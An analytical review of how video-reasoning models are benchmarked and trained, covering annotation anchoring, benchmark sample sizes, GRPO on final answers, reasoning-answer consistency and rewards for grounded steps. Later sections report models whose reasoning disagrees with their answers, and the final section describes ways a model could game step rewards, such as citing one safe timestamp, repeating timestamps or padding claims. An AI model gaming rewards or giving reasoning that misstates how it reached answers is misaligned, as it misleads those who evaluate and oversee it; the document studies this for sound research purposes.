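Suppose the question is how many laps a runner completes. A model's draft lists the four times the runner crosses the line and concludes that there were four laps. Every step is true, so the annotator approves the draft as the reference. Another model reads the lap counter on the scoreboard and also answers "four". It matches only the last of the five reference steps, so its recall is 0.20. An annotator working without a draft might have used the scoreboard too. Starting from a draft therefore favours models that reason like the one that wrote it. Correction rates don't show this bias, because the draft contains no errors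 to correct.

The best measurements of anchoring come from experiments on labelling text. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), experts' labels matched a model's 43.9% of the time when the experts worked alone and 71.5% of the time when they saw its suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes a larger experiment, in which 410 annotators made over 7,000 annotations of subjective material. Seeing a model's suggestions made the annotators more confident but no faster, and moved their labels towards the model's. When the researchers used these annotations to grade the model, its F1 score rose by as much as 0.56 on some labels.

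Anchoring isn't always this strong. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students corrected many of a model's suggestions and seemed less likely to accept its errors.

These percentages may not apply to reasoning steps, because whether a cook adds garlic is much less subjective than whether a post expresses a particular opinion. But annotators must also decide which steps a chain needs, so anchoring probably affects which steps they include more than which steps they judge to be true.

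GPT-4o drafted MMRB's reasoning chains, and the benchmark's scores are consistent with some bias towards it. GPT-4o had a higher process score than o1 (83.7% against 79.3%), although o1 answered more questions correctly (73.4% against 64.0%). This is weak evidence, since o1 may have written less. Any bias was too small to put GPT-4o first, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had a process score of 89.8%.

Drafting steps with several models should reduce the advantage of any one of them. *Beyond Final Answers* (Barrios and Jin, 2026) used four open-weight models from different families to draft steps for CRYSTAL, a benchmark of single images. Software merged similar steps, then a fifth model and a person checked the chains. People sent back fewer than 5% of the chains, which could mean that the drafts were good or that seeing them anchored the checkers' judgment.

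The CRYSTAL results don't settle whether models have an advantage when another model from the same family helped draft the chains. Gemma 3 4B had about the same step F1 as GPT-5 (0.618 against 0.612), despite answering only half as many questions correctly, and a larger Gemma 3 model had helped draft the chains. But GPT-5-mini had the highest step F1, 0.773, and no model from its family was among the drafters.

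Hiding the existing annotation is a more direct safeguard. Asking someone to answer a question independently is a stricter test than asking a reviewer to approve a visible answer. The people who answered the questions in *SocialReasonBench* saw neither the correct options nor the records of the supporting evidence. For *PerceptionComp* (2026), a third annotator independently answered 100 of its questions and agreed with the answer key on 89%.

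A direct test would be to have people annotate reasoning steps for some of the videos without drafts, then score the same models against both sets of steps. Any drop in the drafting model's lead would show how much the drafts had helped it. At the rate reported for *VideoMathQA*, writing steps from scratch for 100 questions would take about 100 hours, which is feasible for a project of this size.

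### How many questions does each task need?

Annotation is expensive, so researchers avoid writing more questions than they need. Cheng and colleagues ran a pilot with 200 questions and concluded that 18 per task were enough for a stable accuracy score and 10 for a stable process score. They used about 50 for each of MMRB's 92 tasks.

The target was a 95% confidence interval no more than 4 percentage points wide. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average, so the standard error can be at most 0.04 / (2 × 1.96) = 0.0102. The standard error is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the scores on individual questions and n is the number of questions.

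An answer is either right or wrong, so s is 0.5 for a model with 50% accuracy, and the required number of questions is (0.5/0.0102)², or about 2,400. Even at 90% accuracy, the number is about 860. The table shows the precision at 50% accuracy.

| Questions | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 18 | ±23 points |
| 50 | ±14 points |
| 200 | ±7 points |
| 2,400 | ±2 points |
| 4,750 | ±1.4 points |

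The figure of 10 questions for the process score is also far too low. It would be right only if the standard deviation between questions were about 3 percentage points, but a chain has around five steps, so missing one changes a question's score by 20 points. With a more realistic standard deviation of 25 points, reaching the target would take about 600 questions.

Cheng and colleagues drew 100 random samples of each size from the 200 pilot questions, which may explain the error. If they treated 100 draws of 18 questions as 1,800 separate results, the standard error would be 0.0102 for a model with 75% accuracy, but repeated draws from the same questions don't add new information.

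MMRB's overall scores are still precise because they cover 4,750 questions, but its scores for individual tasks are not. A ten-point difference between two models on one task could easily be due to chance. For the reasoning models tested on a fifth of the data, the overall score has a margin of error of about ±3 points.

Long videos need even more questions for the same precision, because questions about the same video aren't independent. A model that confuses two characters in a film may get several questions wrong as a result. Writing more questions about each video therefore lowers the cost per question, but each question adds less information. VRBench, for example, has about 9.4 questions per video. If the correlation between results on the same video were 0.1, its 9,468 questions would give about as much precision as 9,468 / (1 + 8.4 × 0.1), or about 5,100, independent ones.

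## Does reinforcement learning on final answers produce sound steps?

Training a model on final answers avoids most of the cost of annotating steps, because it needs only an answer key. Since 2025, many open-weight video models have learned to reason this way, through reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a program rewards those with the right answer, and training makes similar responses more likely. In its basic form, this process doesn't check the steps.

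Critics of these models make three claims, each needing different evidence: that the steps are false, that they contradict the answer, and that the answer doesn't depend on the steps.

### The Video-R1 recipe

Feng, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Video-R1*, started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They first trained it to imitate about 165,000 chains written by the larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a stage known as supervised fine-tuning. They then applied reinforcement learning, drawing on 260,000 questions, fewer than half of them about videos and the rest about images. The method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO):

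1. The model samples several responses to the same question. Video-R1 samples eight.
2. A program rewards each response for a correct answer and for the required format, which puts the reasoning and the answer in separate blocks.
3. The program compares each reward with the others in the group to get the response's advantage.
4. Training makes the words of responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, within limits that keep the model from changing too quickly.

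If r_i is the reward for response i, its advantage is:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The table shows four responses to the earlier question about what a cook adds right after the onions. The correct answer is garlic. All four responses follow the format, so the format reward cancels out.

| Steps | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
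| The onions go in at 3:00 and garlic at 3:10 (true) | Garlic | 1 | +1 |
| The onions go in at 7:20 and garlic at 7:30 (false) | Garlic | 1 | +1 |
| The onions go in at 3:00 and garlic at 3:10 (true) | Ginger | 0 | −1 |
| The onions go in at 3:00 and ginger at 3:10 (false) | Ginger | 0 | −1 |

The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. The same advantage applies to every word of a response, so training reinforces the false chain that reached the right answer by luck as much as the sound one. It also discourages the true steps in the third response.

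A lucky answer gets an even larger advantage when right answers are rare. If only the second response had been right, its advantage would have been +1.73. Lucky answers are also common on multiple-choice questions, since eight random guesses at a four-option question include at least one right answer 90% of the time.

GRPO can still discourage false steps overall, because chains that contain them tend to end in wrong answers more often, as InternVL3.5-8B's did on single images. But training favours true steps only to the extent that the model's answers depend on its steps. If a model reaches its answers without relying on its steps, true and false steps earn the same reward on average.

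With GRPO, the model also learns nothing from a group in which every response gets the same reward, because all the advantages are zero. *FrameGRPO* (2026) attributes some of these cases to basing every response on the same frames, and gives the model different selections of frames instead.

Video-R1 also gives a correct response an extra 0.2 if it is between 320 and 512 tokens long, which can favor a false chain over a sound one. If the false chain in the example were 400 tokens long and the sound one 200, the false chain would have an advantage of 1.17 and the sound one 0.81. Feng and colleagues found that removing this bonus shortened responses and lowered average accuracy, but they didn't test whether the longer chains had more accurate steps.

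### Comparing ordered and shuffled frames

A model can sometimes answer a question about a video from a single frame, without following the order of events. To discourage this, Feng and colleagues modified GRPO so that the model answers each video question eight times with the frames in order and four times with the frames shuffled. If p is the share of right answers with ordered frames and q the share with shuffled frames, each right answer in the ordered group earns a bonus:

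bonus = 0.3 if p ≥ q, and 0 otherwise

If the model is right six times out of eight with ordered frames and two times out of four with shuffled ones, all six right answers get the bonus, including any lucky guesses. This is because the test compares groups and can't identify which chains used the order of events. The bonus also applies to ties, although the text describes it as requiring better results with ordered frames, so right answers to a question that can be answered from one frame could get it too.

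Under the published formula, the bonus often has no effect. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards, so rewards of 1.3 and 0 produce the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. The bonus changes the advantages only when the rewards in a group take at least three different values, as they can with the length bonus or partial credit. In the example with the long false chain, the bonus would change the two positive advantages only from 1.17 and 0.81 to 1.14 and 0.85.

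Feng and colleagues still report that, with 16 frames, the modified method averaged 56.9% accuracy on six benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for ordinary GRPO. On questions that required temporal reasoning, a judge model found such reasoning in 75.0% of responses with the modified method and 60.2% with GRPO. The judge looked for reasoning about time but did not check whether it was correct. Since the bonus changes the advantages so little, some of the improvement may be chance variation between training runs.

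### Do the steps agree with the answer?

*Video-R2* (Maaz, Rasheed and colleagues, 2025) tested Video-R1 and two similar models, VideoChat-R1 and VideoRFT, on 11 video benchmarks under the same conditions, and introduced two scores for the reasoning.

Think-answer consistency (TAC) is the share of correct answers for which the reasoning reaches the same answer. A language model extracts the conclusion from the reasoning, and a program compares it with the final answer.

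The video attention score (VAS) measures how much the reasoning appears to rely on the video. A judge model reads the reasoning without seeing the video and scores it from 0 to 10, and Maaz and colleagues then rescale the score. Despite its name, VAS doesn't use the model's attention weights. Mentions of specific colours, positions and on-screen text raise the score whether or not these details are in the video, so reasoning full of invented details can score well.

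| Model | TAC, all 11 benchmarks | TAC, six reasoning benchmarks | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-R1 | 73.6% | 68.5% | 51.0% |
| VideoChat-R1 | 76.8% | 75.9% | 50.3% |
| VideoRFT | 79.5% | 75.5% | 51.3% |
| Video-R2 | 81.6% | 78.2% | 53.0% |

The training of Maaz and colleagues' own model, Video-R2, also rewards accurate timestamps. Video-R2 had the highest VAS on all 11 benchmarks. Its average was 69.4, which they describe as an 8.6% improvement on VideoRFT.

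About a quarter of Video-R1's right answers followed reasoning that reached a different answer or no clear one. If a question has only one right option and the model answers it correctly, reasoning that points to a different option has a false conclusion. TAC therefore also gives some evidence about whether the reasoning is true, but only for the last step. It can't detect invented evidence in earlier steps when the conclusion matches the answer.

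Google's Gemini models show closer agreement between thinking and output in a different task. In *Do Thought Streams Matter?*, Sharma, Nagaonkar and colleagues (2026) had two versions of Gemini 2.5 describe scenes from about 100 hours of video, using up to ten frames per scene. The models first produced thinking text and then a structured list of subjects, actions, settings and other details. GPT-5 extracted the facts from both texts, and software matched them. Thought coverage is the share of facts in the thinking that reached the output, and output grounding is the share of facts in the output that appeared in the thinking.

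| Model and thinking limit | Average thinking tokens | Thought coverage | Output grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash, 128 tokens | 105 | 85.3% | 76.7% |
| Flash Lite, 512 tokens | 366 | 94.0% | 94.8% |
| Flash Lite, 1,024 tokens | 718 | 95.4% | 96.6% |
| Flash, no limit | 1,021 | 95.3% | 96.4% |

With the tightest limit on thinking, nearly a quarter of the facts in the model's output had not appeared in its thinking. Sharma and colleagues call this "compression-step hallucination", but the extra facts may well be true, because the model still had the frames when it wrote the output. More thinking let the model mention more of what it later reported, and most of the improvement came within the first few hundred tokens.

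The matching is also lenient. A phrase matches any longer phrase that contains it, so "smiling" would match "not smiling". Even perfect overlap would show only that the two texts agree, and both could contain the same mistake. The task also involves much more description than inference.

### Are the steps true?

There is much less evidence on whether reinforcement learning makes steps more or less true. In *GRPO-CARE*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 6,000 questions about what someone in a first-person video should do next. One copy learned to imitate written chains of reasoning, and the other learned through GRPO with a reward for correct answers. On the hardest test, which had new settings and new kinds of task, the original model scored 31.3%, the imitating copy 42.7% and the GRPO copy 46.7%.

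Chen and colleagues found that the imitating copy was more likely than the GRPO copy to invent things. In one video, it described a ball being hit from a tee, which hadn't happened. The GRPO copy didn't make that mistake, but its answer, hitting the ball with a club, didn't match its reasoning, which suggested moving the ball to the tee. Chen and colleagues conclude that GRPO mainly improved perception and did less for reasoning. The accuracy figures support a general improvement, but the conclusion about perception is based on selected examples and attention maps.

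*Video-CoM* (2025) reports contrary evidence. Its model reasons by manipulating the video, for example by returning to a particular segment, and GRPO with a reward only for accuracy often produced weakly grounded manipulations. This evidence is also qualitative. Neither study counts true and false steps in a large sample, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning on answers made false steps more common.

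### Does the answer depend on the steps?

One way to test the steps is to compare a model's accuracy with and without them. *VideoAuto-R1* (2026) did this for existing video reasoning models, including Video-R1. On several benchmarks, the models were less accurate when they reasoned than when they answered directly, and they used more tokens.

In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on still images. They tested five models, including Video-R1, that were built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and learned to reason through reinforcement learning. They suppressed the reasoning by filling the reasoning block with a short, uninformative sentence. Video-R1's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on each of five sets of spatial questions. Another model, ViGoRL-Spatial, improved on all five, by up to 5.2 points.

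Equal accuracy with and without the steps doesn't prove that the steps had no effect, because a model may have got different questions right each time. Without the reasoning, all five models were also less confident, spreading their probability over more possible answers.

When Zhao and colleagues instead started the reasoning with a false statement, accuracy dropped substantially. Adding "But I think" after the false statement recovered much of the lost accuracy. The drop agrees with what Lyu and colleagues found when they inserted false sentences. These results are compatible with a model not needing its reasoning to reach an answer, because the reasoning may still mislead it.

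Misleading captions had a similar effect. Proprietary models, including o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were less affected by both kinds of interference than the open-weight models. Still, a false caption led one of them to a false perception step, in which it reinterpreted a cooler in the picture as a "bucket" to fit the caption.

The consistency figures from Maaz and colleagues also suggest that video models often don't take their answers from the conclusion of their reasoning. On MINERVA, Video-R1 answered 33.9% of the questions correctly. Its answer matched its reasoning in 79.7% of all responses but in only 67.4% of the correct ones. These figures imply that it was right about 29% of the time when its answer followed its reasoning and about 54% of the time when it didn't. When their answers didn't follow their reasoning, VideoChat-R1 was right about 61% of the time and VideoRFT about 52%.

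These figures are well above the 20% expected from guessing, so in these cases the models probably had information about the answer that was missing from the conclusion of their reasoning. Some of the mismatches could be errors by the model that extracted the conclusions, which would exaggerate the difference. On Video-MME, where the questions are easier, Video-R1's answers were about equally accurate whether or not they agreed with its reasoning.

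### Why attention to frames is weak evidence

As a model generates each token, it combines information from earlier tokens, including those that represent video frames, and gives them different weights. These weights, called attention, are easy to measure, so researchers often use them to argue that a model is or isn't using the video.

In *When Thinking Hurts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL 128 frames from each video. They identified the frame that received the most attention when the model gave its answer, then measured that frame's share of attention throughout the reasoning. The share fell as the reasoning grew longer, an effect they call visual forgetting. When they put a second copy of the frame next to the first, the two copies' combined share stayed higher.

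They then trained a small network to choose eight frames to repeat. The table shows how this affected accuracy on Video-MME.

| Model | No repeated frames | Eight random frames repeated | Eight chosen frames repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.9% | 61.5% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 67.0% | 67.3% | 67.9% |

These gains show that emphasising useful frames can help, but not that the model had forgotten them. Attention shares add up to 100%, so a frame's share tends to fall as the chain gets longer, even if the model has already taken what it needs from the frame. Repeating a frame also changed the probability of the right answer when the model answered without reasoning, so the benefit may not come from countering a long chain. Sun and colleagues didn't compare models before and after reinforcement learning, so their results don't show whether training causes or worsens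 the effect.

Attention is even weaker evidence about a particular step. In the golf example from Chen and colleagues, the GRPO model attended strongly to the ball on the tee, but its reasoning never mentioned the ball. The model may have used that information for its answer and not for the step it was writing. A model can also attend to the right frame and misread it. Low attention to a frame doesn't rule out its use in a step, because information from the frame can pass into other tokens early on and reach the step through them.

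Changing the image while keeping the written reasoning fixed is a more direct test. In *The Image Still Has a Say*, Pan, Xu and Shen (2026) did this with single-image questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered incorrectly after reasoning. They replaced each image with a blank, blurred or unrelated one. If an option's probability falls, the original image was supporting it.

By the end of the reasoning, the original image added 7.4 percentage points to the probability of the right option and 1.5 points to that of the wrong option the model chose. So the image still influenced the answer, but the text outweighed it, and the wrong option had the higher probability. In 33.8% of these errors, the model had settled on its wrong option by the middle of the reasoning. To test a step about a video in the same way, researchers could replace the frames the step describes and see whether the model still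 writes it.

### Did reinforcement learning cause the disagreement?

Comparing Video-R1 with the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because Video-R1 went through supervised fine-tuning first. Maaz and colleagues measured each stage of their own training separately. The table shows their results, averaged over the 11 benchmarks, from before they added the reward for timestamps.

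| Stage | Answer accuracy | TAC | VAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, answering directly | 51.9% | – | – |
| Original model, asked to reason | 47.3% | 55.5% | 44.3 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 48.9% | 96.8% | 69.7 |
| After GRPO on answers and format | 52.3% | 76.8% | 68.0 |

The published VAS for the last stage is 61.5, but that equals the average for the six reasoning benchmarks alone. Combining the averages for both benchmark groups gives 68.0, so the models' claims to rely on the video probably changed little.

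Consistency fell much more. Multiplying accuracy by TAC gives a rough estimate of how often the model was right and its reasoning agreed with its answer. This estimate fell from about 47% of questions after supervised fine-tuning to 40% after GRPO, even though accuracy rose. Maaz and colleagues attribute the drop in consistency to shortcuts, because the reward depends on the answer and not on how the model reached it.

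GRPO also left the model only 0.4 points more accurate than the original model answering directly, so most of the gain recovered accuracy the model had lost by reasoning. *Rethinking Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Videos* (2025) describes a similar pattern. Before training, asking the model for concise reasoning lowered its accuracy by 8.1 points on one benchmark of long videos, and GRPO narrowed such gaps without any example reasoning chains.

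The comparison between the last two stages comes closer to isolating the effect of reinforcement learning, but the stages also differed in their questions and frame limits. The GRPO stage used the hardest 30% of the questions and at most 32 frames per video, while supervised fine-tuning used the rest and up to 128 frames. A cleaner control would continue supervised fine-tuning on the hard questions with at most 32 frames.

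*VIDEOP2R* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found the same drop in other models. It compared versions of Video-R1 and VideoRFT from before and after reinforcement learning, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet to extract the conclusions. The reasoning and the answer disagreed in fewer than 5% of responses after supervised fine-tuning and in at least 16% after reinforcement learning.

In both comparisons, the high starting point affects how to interpret the results. Maaz and colleagues had removed inconsistent chains from their training examples, so supervised fine-tuning directly taught the model to be consistent. After GRPO, their model was still more consistent than the original model when asked to reason. Chen and colleagues' GRPO model, which had no supervised fine-tuning, had a consistency rate of 57.9%. That is close to the 55.5% of the original model in Maaz and colleagues' tests, although the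 benchmarks differ. Reinforcement learning may therefore reduce the consistency taught by supervised fine-tuning without making the model less consistent than the original.

Zhao and colleagues tested this possibility on images by applying GRPO directly to Qwen2.5-VL-7B and saving versions of the model during training. They used about 47,000 questions on spatial relations and counting, and rewarded only answers and format. As training went on, accuracy rose but consistency generally declined, even on ordinary questions with no misleading text. Because there was no supervised fine-tuning for GRPO to undo, this is the best evidence that reinforcement learning on answers can itself reduce consistency.

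Adding true and false captions and reasoning to the training questions made the model much better at resisting false captions, but didn't stop the decline. Results also varied between runs that differed only in their random starting conditions, sometimes more than they did between sets of training data. Most of the video studies compare a model before and after a single training run, so they could overstate or understate the effect of training.

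## Can rewarding individual steps make them more accurate?

Training on final answers reinforces a false step whenever the answer is right. Several research groups have tried to prevent this with a process reward, which rewards the model for the quality of its steps as well as for its answer. What the model can learn depends partly on whether the reward treats each step separately.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TimeThink*, published in July 2026, do treat each step separately. Their model has to attach a time interval to every reasoning step. The reward for a step is the highest temporal IoU between its interval and any of the evidence segments listed for the question:

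step reward = max IoU(cited interval, evidence segment)

Words in different steps can then have different advantages:

advantage of a word in a step = A_answer + 0.5 × A_step

A_answer is the ordinary GRPO advantage of the whole response. A_step compares a step's reward with the rewards of all the steps in the group. Words in the final answer get only A_answer.

Suppose two responses to the question about what the cook adds after the onions have the same three steps, one of them false. The first answers "garlic", which is right, and the second answers "ginger". The true steps exactly cite the evidence segments, which run from 3:00 to 3:10 and from 3:10 to 3:20. The six step rewards are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and 1, so A_step is +0.71 for each true step and −1.41 for each false one.

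| Step | Right answer, answer-only reward | Right answer, with step reward | Wrong answer, answer-only reward | Wrong answer, with step reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onions go in at 3:00 (true) | +1 | +1.35 | −1 | −0.65 |
| Ginger goes in at 5:00 (false) | +1 | +0.29 | −1 | −1.71 |
| Garlic goes in at 3:10 (true) | +1 | +1.35 | −1 | −0.65 |

The step reward gives the true steps a higher advantage than the false one, but at this weight, whether the advantage is positive or negative still depends on whether the answer is right. Training therefore slightly reinforces the false step when the answer is right and discourages the true steps when it is wrong. Doubling the weight to 1 would give the false step in the first response an advantage of −0.41. When Li and colleagues tried that weight, their model located events equally well but answered slightly fewer questions correctly.

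The reward also doesn't depend on the claim a step makes. If the false step had cited 3:10 to 3:20 with the same claim that ginger went in, it would have received the full reward. A true step that rules out another moment, such as "nothing goes in at 5:00", receives no reward.

The other four designs give every word in a response the same advantage. Suppose two responses both answer "garlic", but one has three true steps and the other has two true steps and a false one. An answer-only reward would teach the model nothing, because both responses would earn the same reward. A process reward would give the first response an advantage of +1 and the second −1, which would discourage the second response's true steps as strongly as its false one.

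### Rewarding chains that mention what the video shows

*When Thinking Drifts* aimed to keep reasoning chains tied to the footage. It tested 20 kinds of task and found that reasoning first helped models count actions but made them worse at quick perceptual judgements, such as whether the scene had changed. Taking the most common answer from 20 chains usually improved accuracy, so a single chain often goes wrong by chance.

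The researchers argue that an invented detail becomes a premise for everything the model writes after it. If each step has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, a chain of five steps has a 77% chance of containing no errors and a chain of 20 has a 36% chance. These figures are rough, because errors aren't independent and models sometimes correct them. The researchers also argue that the model relies more on the text and less on the video as the chain grows, but they don't measure this directly.

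The reward uses a list of visual details for each training question. Qwen2.5-VL-72B writes the list from the video, the question and the right answer. A text-only judge, Llama-3.1-70B, then decides whether a reasoning chain uses details from the list. If it does and the answer is right, the response earns an extra 0.3.

Because the verdict is yes or no, a chain with one supported detail and four invented ones can earn the same bonus as a chain with no errors. In one published example, the list includes the facts that a climber is using a rope and wearing a harness. The model's chain mentions the rope but states that there is no sign of a harness. It could still pass because it uses a fact from the list.

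Maaz and colleagues check claims individually for Video-R2. A language model extracts every timestamped claim from the model's chain and from a reference chain. Two claims match if their times are close enough and their sentences are similar enough, and each reference claim can match only once. The temporal alignment reward is:

TAR = g × matched claims / timestamped claims in the model's chain

Here g is 1 if the chain's conclusion agrees with the final answer and 0 if it doesn't. A chain with three matches out of four claims scores 0.75, or 0 if it concludes "garlic" and then answers "ginger". The total reward is a weighted sum of this score and the rewards for a correct answer and the right format.

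Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the reference chains, and it too was given the right answers. People checked 500 of the chains and found no factual errors. This is surprising, given that annotators corrected a quarter of GPT-4o's drafts for MMRB, but the short length of these videos, 49 seconds on average, may partly explain it.

### Rewarding boxes and citations

Meng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-o3-Video*, train a model to name objects in its reasoning and give a box and a timestamp for each. If a timestamp is Δ seconds from the nearest annotated moment, it earns:

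time reward = exp(−Δ² / 2σ²)

The value of σ falls from 4 to 1 during training, so a timestamp three seconds off gets a reward of 0.75 at first and 0.01 later. Starting with a strict reward would leave the model with little to learn from, because its early timestamps are rarely accurate.

The model receives a reward for each box equal to its overlap with the annotated box, but only if the box's timestamp is within three seconds of the annotated moment. This rule stops the model from being rewarded for boxing a prominent object at the wrong time. Without it, the model's average score on V-STaR fell from 33.7 to 32.3.

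Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ASSEMBLE*, published in September 2026, reward citations of written evidence. Vision-language models first turn each video into a catalogue of timestamped descriptions. The model being trained, Qwen3.5-9B, never sees the video. It answers from the catalogue and cites the entries that support its answer. The reward is:

R = A + 0.5 × A × P − 0.2T + 0.1F − 0.05L

A is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and P is the share of cited entries that overlap the annotated evidence. T penalises citations that are out of order on questions about time, F rewards the correct format, and L penalises excessive length. Ignoring these last three terms, the reward is 1.5 for a right answer with perfect citations, 1.0 for a right answer with none, and 0 for a wrong answer, whatever its citations.

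### Did the answers and the evidence improve?

The table compares each trained model with the closest published version trained without the process reward. Video-VER is the model from *When Thinking Drifts*. Answer accuracy is averaged across benchmarks where there are several.

| Model and base model | Tested on | Compared with | Answer accuracy | Steps or evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-R2 (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 11 video benchmarks | Same training without the timestamp reward | 52.3% to 53.0% | Reasoning agrees with right answers: 76.8% to 81.6% |
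| Video-VER (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 10 video benchmarks | Original model answering directly | 52.4% to 54.0% | Examples only |
| TimeThink (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | Seven video benchmarks; NExT-GQA for evidence | GRPO without the step reward | 58.6% to 60.2% | Temporal IoU: 34.0 to 35.8 |
| Open-o3 Video (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | V-STaR | Version trained to reason in text only | 58.6% to 61.0% | Combined score (LGM): 41.0 to 46.6 |
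| ASSEMBLE (Qwen3.5-9B) | Samples from Video-Holmes, VRBench and CG-Bench | Same process, rewarded for answers only | 59.9% to 58.3% | Right answers with overlapping citations: 23.8% to 26.3% |

These gains are smaller than the headline figures. *When Thinking Drifts* reports an average gain of 4.0 points for Video-VER, but the comparison is with the original model when asked to reason, and reasoning made that model less accurate. TimeThink averages only 0.4 points more than the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

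Video-VER also scores 3.4 points higher on average than Video-R1, which had similar training without the evidence reward. Almost all of this lead comes from three benchmarks, including gains of 18.6 and 8.9 points on two hallucination tests. An evidence reward should help most on such tests, but Video-VER also had different training data, and there is no version of it trained without the reward. Replacing the question-specific details with general captions lowered the average score by only 0.4 points.

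Open-o3 Video raised accuracy on V-STaR's "what" questions from 33.5% to 61.0%, but the text-only version reached 58.6%. About 2.0 points of the 5.6-point difference in LGM between the two versions come from the extra right answers, and the other 3.6 or so come from better timestamps and boxes. The reward doesn't account for all of those 3.6 points, because the text-only version's fine-tuning examples also lacked spatio-temporal evidence.

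Wu and colleagues compared ASSEMBLE with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the full test sets, giving both models the same text catalogues. ASSEMBLE's accuracy was 59.2%, against 58.3% for Gemini. This 0.9-point lead could be due to chance, because the margins of error on the separate benchmarks are about 2 to 4 points. Gemini reached 60.1% when it received 16 frames from each video. ASSEMBLE had a larger lead in "grounded accuracy" (25.4% against 18.7%), which counts a response only if it is right and at least half of its citations overlap the annotated evidence.

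The comparison in the table is a better test of ASSEMBLE's reward. The full reward raised grounded accuracy by 2.6 points but lowered answer accuracy by 1.6 points, including a drop of 3.5 points on VRBench. Improving citations may therefore make the answers somewhat less accurate.

### Did anything other than the training metric improve?

If researchers train and test a model on the same metric, a higher score may show only that the model has learned to satisfy that metric. For Video-R2, Maaz and colleagues mainly report think-answer consistency, which the model also needs to earn the timestamp reward. VAS, their judge model's score for how much the reasoning appears to rely on the video, rose only from 68.0 to 69.4 and didn't change on the six reasoning benchmarks. The main results don't include a test of whether the timestamps became more accurate.

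TimeThink provides stronger evidence because it was tested on separate datasets with their own annotations, although a model produced the evidence segments for its training. On Charades-STA, where the task is to find a described event, temporal IoU rose from 52.4 to 55.3. On NExT-GQA, IoP rose from 37.4 to 40.3, although training rewarded IoU, not IoP. The share of questions with both a right answer and a right interval rose less, from 28.2% to 29.1%. These tests grade one interval per question, so they don't show whether the interval attached to each step was right.

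V-STaR has a similar limitation for Open-o3 Video, because its "when" and "where" questions are separate. Meng and colleagues also tested whether the timestamps in the reasoning mattered. On 150 questions, removing the frames nearest to those timestamps reduced accuracy from 68.7% to 66.0%, while removing random frames reduced it to 68.0%. The two conditions differ by only three questions.

Wu and colleagues also compared ASSEMBLE's citations with Gemini's by temporal IoU. ASSEMBLE's were worse on VRBench (11.8 against 17.7), about the same on Video-Holmes and slightly better on CG-Bench. On EG-VQA, which also checks the description of each piece of evidence, reinforcement learning raised EG-F1 from 38.8 to 41.5. The gain is informative because the citation reward covered only timing, but the comparison doesn't separate that reward's effect from the effect of the reward for right answers.

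Wu and colleagues also removed the entries that ASSEMBLE had cited and ran it again. Average accuracy fell from 59.2% to 54.3%. It fell only to 57.8% when they removed a similar amount of other text, so the cited evidence mattered for some answers. But ASSEMBLE kept most of its accuracy without that evidence, perhaps because other entries contained the same information. The researchers didn't repeat this test on the version rewarded only for answers, so we don't know whether the citation reward made the model rely more on what it cites.

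The main results for these five models do not include human judgements of whether the trained model's steps are true. There is therefore better evidence that rewards improve the model's choice of moments than that they improve what it says about those moments.

### How could a model game the reward?

Rewarding recall would encourage a model to cite many timestamps in the hope that some are right. Maaz and colleagues reward precision instead, so a chain with four matches among 20 timestamps earns only 0.2. But a model can then earn the full reward by citing one safe moment and leaving out the rest of the evidence. Open-o3 Video, whose reward also averages over timestamps, cited an average of only 1.37 timestamps per question in the sample of 150. That may be enough for many questions, but the reward does little to encourage citing more.

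Repetition can also raise an average. Under Open-o3 Video's formula, one accurate timestamp and one very inaccurate one score about 0.5, but stating the accurate one three times would raise this to 0.75. Under Video-R2's formula, the repeats wouldn't match anything new, so the score would fall to 0.25. Video-VER's yes-or-no judge is more vulnerable to extra claims. If each claim had an independent 20% chance of matching the list of visual details, a chain with ten claims would have an 89% chance of at least one match.

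A model could exploit a reward based on IoP by predicting very short intervals. TimeThink avoids this by using IoU. Li and colleagues also tried two other versions, one that gave a reward only above an IoU threshold and one that averaged the IoU over all the evidence segments. They describe both as vulnerable to reward hacking, but their reported scores show only that both performed worse.

ASSEMBLE can't shorten its intervals, which are fixed by the catalogue, but it can benefit from long ones because any overlap with the annotated evidence counts. On Video-Holmes, its citations cover 52% of the video on average. When Wu and colleagues replaced them with random entries of similar number and length, grounded accuracy fell only from 16.8% to 15.7%. Before reinforcement learning, the same replacement lowered it from 12.1% to 11.3%. Most of the gain from reinforcement learning on this benchmark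 may therefore have come from citing entries that were more likely to overlap the evidence by chance. The test isn't very sensitive, though, because about half of the random draws reproduced the original citations. On VRBench and CG-Bench, ASSEMBLE's citations beat random ones by 14 and 23 points.

None of the five rewards detects when a model chooses its answer first and looks for evidence afterwards. ASSEMBLE's process encourages this because the model proposes an answer before it assesses the evidence. On VRBench, the first answer was right 80.6% of the time. The later stages corrected five wrong answers but made 17 right ones wrong, which reduced accuracy to 78.1%. In a separate comparison, removing the initial proposal lowered accuracy from 77.7% to 72.2%, so committing to an answer early seems to help, even though the evidence is then less useful for understanding how the model chose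 it.

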